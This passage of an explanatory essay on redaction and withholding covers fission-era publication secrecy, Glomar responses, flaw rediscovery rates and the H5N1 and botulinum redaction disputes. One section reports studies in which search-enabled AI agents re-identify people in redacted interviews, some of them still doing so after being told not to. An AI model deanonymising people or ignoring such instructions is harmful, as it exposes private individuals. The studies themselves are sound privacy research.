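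Correcting a released document also creates two versions of it. After survivors' details appeared in January 2026, the Justice Department said it would take down the flagged documents, redact them again and republish them. Outsiders had already archived the first release. DW used hashes to find files that had changed under the same name, and some of these had further redactions. The department still had good reason to make the correction, because most people will see only the later version. But anyone with the archive can compare the two and quickly find the passages officials decided to hide, as a reader could with the two editions of the Smyth report.

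To prevent this, the holder needs to keep a single master copy with one set of cuts, and search for drafts, duplicates and earlier releases before it goes out. She should also be wary of making different cuts for different readers. If the researcher gives an insurer the attack commands without the model number, and gives engineers the model number without the commands, the insurer and an engineer can combine their copies to get the full report.

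### Inference from what remains

A reader may also work out the missing content by combining the remaining text with public sources. The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had only public sources to work from. Governments use a similar argument, often called the *mosaic argument*, to withhold records that look harmless. They say an adversary could combine many harmless pieces of information into something harmful. The legal scholar David Pozen objected in 2005 that governments overuse this argument. It is easy to overuse because any fact might turn out to be the one an adversary needs, and officials can refuse to explain how on the grounds that the explanation would reveal the harmful information.

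The argument was hard to test when an expert needed weeks to assemble the pieces. AI agents that search the web have made testing it cheap, at least where the missing piece is a person's identity. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about the use of AI at work, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and had an agent search for the publications. The agent found the publications in six cases, for less than $0.50 and in about four minutes per attempt. Some were dissertations, which have a single author and so point to one person. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

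Other researchers had similar results. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, stripped the names, links and account handles from online profiles and had agents look for the owners. Their method also identified nine of 33 scientists in the Anthropic interviews. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, revisited a well-known case in which researchers had identified Netflix customers from anonymous film ratings. With the fewest clues, agents identified 79.2% of the people, while an older matching method identified 56.0%.

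No list of correct identities existed for these interviews, so Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built a test with known answers. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on the discussion site Reddit. The best models identified the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three models identified 15% to 28% without searching, using only what they had learned in training.

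The researchers then compared remedies on 143 interviews that at least one model had identified. The next table shows the average success rate across 12 model set-ups.

| Treatment of the text | Average identified |
|---|---|
| No further redaction | 75.1% |
| Names and places masked by standard software | 62.0% |
| The same, then paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Telling phrases redacted by a model trained on earlier attacks | 35.1% |
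| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |

After the standard masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews. The masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, and the clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job, a project and a span of years mentioned together. False details did not always mislead the models. Several attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and kept the right name. When a model had the right name in its search results but did not choose it, it usually named a specific wrong person instead.

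These rates are high partly because everyone in the test had described themselves online. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of the real Anthropic interviews, they found matches that held up for 43 people, or 3.4%. That rate is a better guide to an average interview.

The agents succeed because the answer is already on the web. The attack commands in the controller report may not be written down anywhere else, in which case an attacker would have to rediscover them by working on the device. So these studies are weak evidence of how easily he could recover the six pages. They are more relevant to the list of waterworks that the researcher cut. If the remaining pages mention an island plant that replaced its pumps in 2019, an agent could probably identify the plant.

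A language model can also infer hidden facts during training. Developers sometimes consider removing dangerous facts from the training text. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could rebuild such a fact from hints scattered over many documents. They trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements of the distance between an unnamed "City 50337" and cities at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. No single statement named the city or gave enough information to locate it. After training, the model could say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning.

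The result was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns, and the model already had a lot of information about Paris. A laboratory method that nobody has published would be much harder to infer. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studied a related ability, in which models use facts from earlier training to explain examples they are given later. Agents that search openly are the more immediate concern for someone about to release a document, because they need no special training and can check their guesses.

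Telling models to refuse does not reliably prevent them from identifying people. When Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone, the average success rate fell to 21.6%, but some models hardly complied. In 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it. Two of the five best set-ups used models that anyone can download and run without a company's safeguards.

### What to check before release

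The researcher can test the 24 pages against all of this in a day or two:

1. Extract all the text and metadata from the finished file with at least two tools, look for earlier versions inside it, and search for every term she removed.
2. For each short gap, list the words that would make sense there and count how many fit the space. If only a handful do, widen the cut or use a placeholder of fixed length.
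3. Collect every other version that has left her hands, including drafts, slides and copies sent to the manufacturer, and compare them with the one she is about to publish.
4. Besides the skilled colleague who tries to restore the commands, set an AI agent with web search the same task.

*Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) scores the last kind of test by having a language model reconstruct the removed passages and measuring the share of removed words it gets right. That works for names but can mislead for dangerous content. An attacker who recovers one crucial command out of 200 lines scores very low but may have all he needs. The score can also miss a method described in different words, which works just as well. She should therefore check whether the reconstruction would work, which for the controller means trying it on a device.

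A failed attempt is only weak reassurance. If ten capable people each have an independent 5% chance of restoring the pages, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 40%, well above the 29% at which withholding became the better choice in the model. The agent she tests with may also refuse a request that another would accept, and next year's agents will probably be better. The test also carries a small risk, because the agent's search queries go to outside companies. She can reduce this risk by running a downloadable model on her own computer and reading the queries before they go out.

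Careful formatting can remove leftover text and hide the width of a gap, and good record-keeping can prevent most conflicting copies, but neither stops a reader from inferring what was removed from the text that remains. If the agent names a waterworks from a description of its pumps, the redactor has to cut or blur the description too, or keep those pages from the public. She can't cut, blur or withhold the advice to block outside software updates, because engineers need it.

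## How complete withholding fails, and what it costs

If the researcher withholds the whole controller report, readers can't measure the gap left by a redaction or reason from the text around it. But somebody else may make the same discovery, or people may notice that she has gone quiet. Both happened when physicists tried to stop publishing on nuclear fission in 1939, which is probably the best-documented attempt to withhold a whole line of research.

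### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

Fission is the splitting of a uranium nucleus when a neutron hits it. If each split releases enough neutrons, they can split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard suggested in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he was considering then.

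Szilard heard about fission in New York in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered his plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" Each man thought he was the cautious one. Fermi wanted to play down a danger he considered unlikely, while Szilard wanted to assume it was real and take precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose laboratory in Paris was working on the same problem. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that English, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission released neutrons. The letter said a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

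The Columbia group had found the same thing independently, and on 16 March it sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. After an argument with Szilard and Edward Teller, Fermi agreed to have the journal delay publication. When Fermi learned of Joliot's note, he said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which would determine whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. He also thought Joliot would have to join them eventually, because the Americans could read his results without showing him theirs.

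At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support.

Joliot's team had several reasons to refuse:

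- They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all.
- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy.
- Anyone who broke the agreement would get the credit, and the French needed the credit to raise money for research on nuclear power.
- As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the plan.
- Copies passing among four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

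An American press release had also mistakenly reported that the Washington group had already found the same neutrons. In his final cable, Joliot said his opinion was "to publish now". Smyth writes instead, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth report), that Joliot apparently refused because one letter had gone to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart's account is probably more reliable, since he had the cables and interviewed people who took part.

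On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the note convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany then warned their governments, and both countries began official research. Weart says the appeal came very close to succeeding before it failed disastrously.

He may overstate how close the agreement came to holding. If ten laboratories each have a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all ten keep it is only about 35%. Joliot would also have been right to expect leaks. But the French publication prompted official programmes to start when they did, and even a year's delay might have mattered with war about to begin.

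### The committee of 1940 and the graphite result

The war made physicists in Britain, France and Germany stop publishing on fission, but American physicists continued, and Szilard kept pressing them to stop. In February 1940 he withheld his own paper arguing that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He also saw that silence harmed young physicists more than famous ones, and suggested paying them compensation.

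Szilard's most important success was keeping a measurement of carbon secret. The reactor he had in mind needed a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbed very few, so graphite, a common form of carbon, would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but George Pegram, a senior physicist who looked after the group, eventually asked him to keep it secret, and he did.

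In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper. But on 15 June Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, two physicists at Berkeley, published the first step of the same process, not realising that their work had anything to do with fission. Withholding a whole subject is generally difficult because people can't hold back a result they don't know is dangerous, and warning them means telling more people the secret.

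Physicists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had proposed a review committee under the National Research Council. Smyth dates the proposal to April, and Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. Journal editors agreed to send papers on fission to Breit's committee before printing them. The members circulated the papers by mail, let harmless ones through and held back the others, which Breit expected to publish later with their original dates. Within a few weeks they controlled everything that American journals printed about fission, without government help.

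The main evidence that this secrecy worked is a German mistake about graphite. Later in 1940, German scientists measured carbon and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned instead to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen called deuterium, and never got enough of it. Weart writes that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed" if the Americans had published their measurement of carbon.

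That wording is rightly cautious, because although historians accept that the Americans kept the number secret and that the German measurement was wrong, it is much less certain that publication would have brought Germany close to a bomb. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that the German project involved perhaps 1,000 people. When the armaments minister asked its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, what he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. Some historians also give the bad measurement less weight because German army officials later had evidence that purer graphite might work and still preferred heavy water because of cost.

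The silence also kept friendly scientists in Britain from learning the American figure for carbon. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were committed to deuterium, and the British followed their lead and considered carbon an unlikely choice. If they had received the figure privately, as Szilard's 1939 plan would have allowed, they could have avoided this mistake without Germany learning anything.

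### What Flerov noticed

Georgy Flerov was a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit. In April 1942, after earlier letters to the official in charge of science had gone unanswered, he wrote to Stalin to urge work on uranium. Pais (1990) reports in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* that Flerov had noticed that recent physics journals from the United States, Britain and Germany did not mention fission, and had correctly inferred that scientists there were secretly working on something.

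The silence was easy to spot. American physicists had written freely about fission until mid-1940. TIME reported that two national scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* was coming out once a month instead of twice. Flerov may also have noticed that Americans did not respond to his own discovery. According to a third-hand story repeated by the bookseller Ptak, this helped convince the Soviets that the Americans had a bomb project.

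Flerov could have been wrong, because the missing papers made a secret fission project more likely but didn't prove that one existed. Most Soviet physicists had dropped nuclear research for war work in 1941, and he might have supposed that the Americans had all done the same and gone to work on radar.

Historians are doubtful about the claim in some popular accounts that his letter started the Soviet bomb project. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's history of the project in The New York Review of Books (1995), wrote that it wasn't clear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, told an interviewer only that it may have played some role.

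Stalin's government had much better information from spies. A secret British report that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but at first nobody acted on it. German troops were advancing on the city, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, Holloway connects Stalin's September 1942 order with other information, about German work, and doesn't mention Flerov's letter. The project stayed small until the bombing of Hiroshima.

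So the episode is good evidence that an expert can detect withholding from silence alone, but weak evidence that the silence gave Stalin the bomb any sooner. Spies did far more damage to American and British secrecy than the missing papers did. In the model of the controller report, the risk from spies is the 10% chance that a withheld report leaks. That figure would be far too low for a government project with thousands of workers.

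### Neither confirm nor deny

The Americans would have had to keep printing harmless papers about fission at about the old rate to hide their silence. Officials who answer questions about secrets face the same problem, and many respond that they can "neither confirm nor deny" that a document or project exists. Americans call this a *Glomar response*. The CIA used it in the 1970s when a journalist asked for records about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship it had used to recover part of a sunken Soviet submarine.

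The answer protects a secret only if officials also give it when they have nothing to hide. Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 10% chance that the researcher has an unpublished report on a certain controller. If she has one, she always refuses to comment. What the journalist should conclude from a refusal depends on how often she would also refuse if she had no report:

| How often she refuses when she has no report | Chance that she has one, after a refusal |
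|---|---|
| Always | 10% |
| Half the time | 18% |
| One time in ten | 53% |
| Never | 100% |

In the first row the journalist learns nothing, but in the last the refusal reveals as much as a confession would. The Atomic Energy Commission's "no comment" policy had this weakness whenever officials applied it unevenly.

It is hard to consistently refuse to say whether one knows of a flaw, because a truthful "no" is often useful. A worried plant engineer might ask a researcher whether she knows of any unrepaired flaw in his controllers. If she doesn't, she could reassure him by saying so, but then the next engineer who gets a refusal will know that she has found one. She therefore has to adopt the policy before she has found anything, and accept that she will sometimes leave people worried for no reason.

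She could also lie and say "no" every time. That would hide the secret better, but it would mislead the engineers who rely on her, and once someone found out, nobody could trust her denials.

### How long until someone else finds it

Even if nobody notices the researcher's silence, others can still find the flaw in the controller. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often this happens with software. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* examined a private collection of more than 200 programs that exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, drew on public records for widely used software such as web browsers, and found that 15% to 20% of the flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

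The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The flaws in RAND's collection belonged to people who wanted them to stay hidden and would have had little use for flaws that were easy to find. Many researchers search browsers for flaws, often for a reward, so duplicate discoveries are common. Industrial controllers get less attention, so the lower figure may suit them better. But RAND could count only the discoveries that became known, so its figure is too low if attackers found some of the flaws and kept quiet.

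A yearly rate can be turned into the time until outsiders have found half the flaws. If they find a share *r* of the remaining flaws each year, the share still secret after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. Setting this equal to one half gives

*t* = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *r*)

For *r* = 0.057, this is 0.693 / 0.0587, or about 12 years.

| Found by others each year | Found within five years | Time until half are found |
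|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 25% | 12 years |
| 15% | 56% | 4.3 years |
| 20% | 67% | 3.1 years |
| 50% (assumed) | 97% | 1 year |

The formula uses the same rate for every year. But people probably find the easy flaws first, so flaws that survive for a few years may last longer than the table shows.

Both estimates also predate AI systems that find flaws in bulk, like the Anthropic model mentioned at the start. If several groups run similar systems over the same software, they will probably find many of the same flaws, perhaps within weeks of one another. The table therefore includes a rate of 50%, which is a guess. These systems could also make some products safer, because a manufacturer that runs one first can repair the flaws before an attacker finds them. A holder who relies on the 2017 rates today probably overestimates how long her secret will last.

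Rediscovery weakens the case for withholding. In the model, the expected harm over five years was 12 for withholding, 9.8 for restricted sharing and 15 for full publication. Suppose those numbers left out rediscovery, that outsiders find flaws at RAND's rate, and that half of the finders are attackers. There is then about a 13% chance that an attacker finds the flaw within five years. If finding it helps him as much as reading the report would have, the expected harm rises to 14.3 for withholding and 11.2 for restricted sharing, and stays at 15 for full publication. The increase is larger for withholding because the plants are still undefended when the attacker finds the flaw.

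This is somewhat too pessimistic, because an attacker who finds the flaw in the fourth year has only a year left to use it. But if outsiders find 15% of flaws a year, the expected harm of withholding is about 17, which is worse than publishing everything.

Scientists often rediscover each other's results because they are working on the same obvious next question. The groups in New York and Paris detected the neutrons from fission within the same few weeks. Holloway writes that physicists in several countries were also following the same lines of research on the bomb. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated in an unpublished paper that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. They had started from a published paper by Peierls on how to calculate the necessary amount, and Peierls wrote in his memoirs that he had wondered whether to publish it. His doubts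 were reasonable, but since Zeldovich and Khariton could do the rest of the calculation, they might well have worked out the method too.

*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Physics Today, 2012) recounts that some of the scientists who had built the American bomb argued after the war that there was "no secret to be kept". In late 1945, nine young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania started from the Smyth report and extrapolated from it where their own knowledge allowed. By early 1946 they had compiled a technical book that worried the War Department. Like the participants in the Nth Country Experiment two decades later, they worked on paper and already knew that the bomb had worked. The "no secret" claim is fair about the physics but less so about the engineering, for which the Soviet Union needed four years, a detailed description from a spy and hundreds of thousands of workers.

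### Removing something that is already public

A holder sometimes tries to withhold a document after it has been published. In April 2013 France's domestic intelligence agency wanted Wikipedia to remove a French article about Pierre-sur-Haute, a military radio station in the mountains. When Wikipedia's parent organisation declined, the agency summoned a French volunteer who could delete pages and pressed him to delete the article. He complied and told the other volunteers why. Another editor soon restored the article, and it briefly became the most read page on French Wikipedia.

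The agency never said publicly which passage it objected to, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the article could have done. But almost nobody had been reading it, so there was hardly any attention hazard until the agency's demand created one. The volunteer had no reason to keep the demand quiet.

In a similar case in 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko posted a thought experiment about a future AI that would punish people who had known it might exist but had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky, who ran the site, deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea, which became known as *Roko's basilisk*, for several years. He was concerned about information that harms whoever knows it, the narrow sense of "infohazard". The ban made the idea famous well beyond the site, as might also have happened with a weapon design.

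The site left a notice in place of each deleted comment, and in 2012 critics published a screenshot of dozens of these notices. Deleting comments without a notice would have prevented that screenshot, but anyone with an archived copy could have shown that comments were missing. The moderators would then have had to explain why they had hidden the deletions.

There is some quantitative evidence that sudden censorship can backfire. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) studied China's blocking of Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of September 2014. They found that the block led millions of people to get software for evading censorship. Many then used it to reach other sites that China had long blocked, including Twitter and Facebook, where they could read political material they had not looked for before.

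But Instagram was part of many people's daily lives, so they had a strong reason to get around the block. Few people would make the same effort for a technical report they had never heard of. The study is therefore better evidence about blocking a popular service than about removing an obscure document.

The famous cases are also misleading in another way, because successful removals rarely become known. Suppose officials ask 100 authors to take something down, 95 agree without telling anyone, and the other five go to the press. Newspaper readers will see five requests and five failures, although only 5% of the requests failed. Szilard's and Turner's delayed papers are successes of this kind. Weart could describe them in 1976 because researchers had by then gained access to the private papers of the people involved.

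Some failures also stay hidden. An attacker who copied a document before its removal won't announce that they have it, so a holder who hears nothing afterward can't be sure the removal worked. For the same reason, nobody knows what share of removals succeed.

Bostrom limits his warning to "clumsy" attempts to suppress discussion, which seems a sensible distinction. If the researcher accidentally puts all 30 pages on her website and notices an hour later, she should take them down and check how many people downloaded them, but she should not send threatening letters to strangers. If hundreds of people already have copies, she will probably do more good by telling the manufacturer and the plants at once.

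### What secrecy costs the people who keep it

Even if withholding works perfectly against attackers, it can keep information from people who need it to make decisions. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, an essay on American nuclear policy, describes this happening after 1945. President Truman regarded the bomb as a last resort and avoided discussing its use. As a result, he and other senior decision makers outside the Atomic Energy Commission, who were responsible for nuclear policy, didn't know how many bombs the country had as the number grew.

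Keeping a number from the Soviet Union doesn't require keeping it from the president, as the essay itself argues. It accepts that dividing up secrets limits what any one spy can steal, but says that people whom a government can't trust with the facts shouldn't be making its plans. This is right in principle, but secrets tend not to be shared unless somebody insists. The Los Angeles Review of Books describes a top-secret meeting after the first Soviet atomic test at which even congressmen had to resolve to press the Secretary of Defense for information.

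Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. In the 1950s the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, planned to use nearly all of its weapons in a first strike, although President Eisenhower opposed using them first. According to the essay, the planners had no stated war aims that would have limited the number of targets, and ignored many known effects of the weapons. Analysts at the RAND Corporation criticised the strategy, but the command could easily dismiss their criticism because it hadn't shared its intelligence with them.

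Secrecy was probably not the only cause. Rivalry between the armed services also encouraged each to ask for more weapons. A badly coordinated government can make bad plans from public information, but a bad plan is easier to defend when critics haven't seen it.

Withholding harms science in the same way. The wrong German measurement of carbon was in a secret report, so no foreign physicist could challenge it. A reviewer in Inference recalls that when the American government declassified one field of research and presented it at a conference in Geneva alongside similar British and Soviet work, it turned out that "the Russians had more to teach us than we them". There was therefore no American lead for the secrecy to protect, if that had been its purpose.

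Criticism doesn't have to be public. The same essay recommends vigorous argument inside secure groups, and Breit's committee did something similar when it circulated papers for comment. How well this works depends on who is in the group. A dozen colleagues who share the author's assumptions may miss what an outsider would notice immediately, and members who owe their jobs to a project are unlikely to say it should stop.

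The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secrecy serves the people who control it. In his view, secrecy tends to corrupt insiders by giving them power and shielding their decisions from criticism, so openness strengthens an open society even when its rivals can read what it publishes.

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific leader of the Soviet atomic bomb project, read spies' reports that he could share with hardly anyone. When he told his colleagues which approach would work, they admired his scientific intuition. Kurchatov was a capable physicist following the rules, and nothing suggests that he wanted undeserved credit, but he got it because his colleagues couldn't see his sources. People with worse motives can use the same secrecy to hide waste, or a flaw they should have fixed years ago.

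Kantrowitz's argument doesn't show that a particular secret is harmless, because a person who may gain from secrecy may still be right about the danger. Szilard gained nothing obvious from withholding his reactor paper and gave up the chance to publish first. The argument is also stronger for publishing mistakes and policies than for publishing methods of attack. Publishing an outline of the Strategic Air Command's war plans would have let citizens object to them, but the public has little use for six pages of controller commands.

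There is more reason to suspect the motives of the controller's manufacturer than Szilard's. The manufacturer would save money and avoid embarrassment if the researcher never published anything, though it can truthfully say that the commands are dangerous. She can accept that as a reason to withhold the six pages but not the other 24, which the plants need.

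## Three biology papers that tested redaction

The imaginary report could be redacted by publishing 24 of its pages and withholding the other six. Biologists have tried this with real findings, most publicly with two papers on bird flu in 2011. One of their main difficulties was getting the removed text to the people who needed it.

### Bird flu in ferrets

Two laboratories had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. Until then, scientists hadn't known whether the virus could evolve to spread between mammals. The results were a useful warning for health officials, but the papers also explained how the laboratories had altered the virus.

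The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish them without certain details. The medical news site MDedge reported that the board objected to the methods sections. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board wanted to tell the world that H5N1 might cause a pandemic without giving anyone the means to make the virus.

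The idea was already public when the board began its review. *H5N1*, an online timeline of the dispute, lists reports on Fouchier's work in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* in September 2011. The *New Scientist* report was about how easily someone could deliberately engineer a pandemic. On 30 December three leaders of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, defended it in the *Washington Post* under the headline "A flu risk worth taking". The National Academies' *Official Statements* (2013) also lists an article in *Science* a month later, in which the board explained why the findings were concerning. By then anyone who followed the news closely knew that two teams had succeeded and where they worked.

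The argument over redaction probably made more people aware of the idea, though nobody has measured how many of them were dangerous. Redaction could still have protected the details. The board noted that both studies used well-known techniques, so a skilled flu laboratory might have repeated much of the work without those details once it knew the result was possible. Less skilled readers would have needed the methods more, although the trial with laboratory novices suggests that few of them could have followed them.

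### Who would have received the missing methods

The details were supposed to help laboratories that track bird flu. If they knew which mutations to look for, they might recognise a dangerous strain in poultry before it infected many people. A redacted paper would describe the danger but omit the mutations, so the board's plan needed a separate way to give these laboratories the full text.

In March 2012 the board was still calling for a secure way to share such information with people who had a legitimate need. It wrote that this was essential and that many of the obstacles were legal. Two American laws may have been among them. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, so the government might have struggled to keep a full manuscript in its files confidential. Export-control rules restrict sending some technical information abroad. They generally exempt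 published research, but a methods section deliberately left unpublished might not qualify. Export restrictions would have been a serious problem for H5N1, because many of the officials who most needed the details worked in countries where the virus was circulating.

The board read the full manuscripts and discussed the findings with journal editors, flu experts and security officials from several countries. Unpublished data also came up at a World Health Organization meeting in February. This sharing was limited to the people deciding what to do with the papers, and it gave veterinary laboratories no way to apply for them.

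### Why the board changed its mind

The authors clarified several points at the February meeting, and both then revised their papers. *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, describes two changes to Fouchier's paper. The new version made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets, and it discussed the public health benefits at greater length because *Science* had given him more space. Some of the original alarm may therefore have arisen because the first version was short and left out reassuring facts.

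The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further scientific corrections. The two sides disagreed mainly about the following points:

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | Probably not, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly harmful and able to spread through the air | Yes, because the viruses spread through the air and seemed as harmful as the strain they came from |
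| Would the details help defenders? | Yes, with surveillance, with judging which wild strains were most dangerous, and with decisions on vaccines | Not soon, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread |
| Would wild viruses change in the same way? | The latest field data suggested that knowing the specific changes could help | Perhaps not, and looking for the laboratory's changes might distract from more important ones |
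| What about other countries? | Redaction could look like hoarding health information and damage cooperation | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of sharing these data would probably not arrive soon |

The disagreement about harmfulness was about facts, and under the board's own standard, its decision depended on those facts. The board supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant risk in the near term, or the risk was too great for any benefit to justify.

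The expected-harm model shows how much the answers matter. Set the harm from withholding at 1, and suppose the majority thought that the full paper would make an attack 1.2 times as likely and avert 30% of the harm. Suppose they also thought that the redacted paper would make an attack 1.1 times as likely and avert 10%. The minority might have put the same figures at 3 times and 10% for the full paper, and 1.5 times and 5% for the redacted one. (All of these numbers are invented.)

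| Option | Majority's expected harm | Minority's expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 | 3 × 0.9 = 2.70 |
| Redaction, no access to the rest | 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 | 1.5 × 0.95 = 1.43 |
| Withholding | 1 | 1 |

Redaction ranks second on both views. If the details help defenders a lot and attackers a little, the journal should print them. If they mostly help attackers, even the redacted version may do more harm than good. A member who accepted the majority's view of the danger but the minority's view of the benefits would get 1.08 for full publication and 1.05 for redaction, so withholding would be slightly better.

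The lack of a channel for sharing the full text may also have contributed to the reversal, because it made redaction less useful, but it can't be the whole explanation. The channel was missing for both papers, yet six members approved Kawaoka's paper and rejected the other because of what was in them. They thought Kawaoka's data would be less directly useful to an attacker because he had worked with less virulent strains. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said he believed a better understanding of the public health implications had influenced the board.

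The board kept one restriction, that Fouchier's paper should not include any additional information that would let someone build a virus both highly harmful and able to spread between mammals through the air. Readers of the finished paper would see no gap, because Fouchier and his coauthors would leave such material out from the start.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services accepted the recommendations in April, and both papers later appeared in full. It is hard to say who was right about the benefits. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), an outspoken critic of such experiments, argues that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits before the controversy began. He also points out that the next pandemic came from a coronavirus, so the work didn't predict it. That is a fair reply to anyone who promised that the work would predict pandemics. But the majority mainly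 made the more modest claim that the details would improve surveillance of H5N1, and one pandemic from another family of viruses doesn't refute that.

By the time the board first saw the papers, the experiments were finished and the press had covered them. The board said that somebody should identify such problems early in the research rather than when a manuscript is ready to print. A funder who had raised the question in the first month could have privately arranged how to share the methods or decided against the experiment.

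### The botulinum toxin that wasn't new

The California team that withheld a botulinum toxin's genetic sequence in 2013 believed the toxin was the first new type found in more than 40 years. Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known. Doctors treat exposure with antitoxins, which are antibodies that bind to the toxin. The team had found bacteria that made the apparent new type in a baby with botulism, and none of the standard antitoxins for the seven known types worked against it in the team's tests.

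The researchers withheld the sequence voluntarily. CIDRAP reported that they feared someone could use it to make the toxin before anyone had developed a treatment. Scientific American contrasted their decision with the flu dispute and reported that the journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed.

Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin later found that the toxin resembled known types, and that existing antitoxin against one of them neutralised it completely. The antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile also worked, according to GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014). The journal's condition for releasing the sequence, a working antitoxin, had therefore been met before the paper came out, but nobody knew it.

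The most alarming claim in the announcement was false, so it was not an information hazard by Bostrom's definition. The researchers couldn't have known the claim was false, and their evidence made it reasonable to withhold the sequence. But that decision relied on a single laboratory's tests, and withholding the sequence made those tests harder for other people to check.

GBH reported that the CDC had waited two years to receive the bacteria from the public health department that identified them. That wait clearly delayed the correction, since the CDC needed the toxin to test antitoxins against it. But no evidence shows that the decision to withhold the genetic sequence held up the shipment of the bacteria. A laboratory can be slow to send a dangerous organism for many reasons, including permits, paperwork and rivalry.

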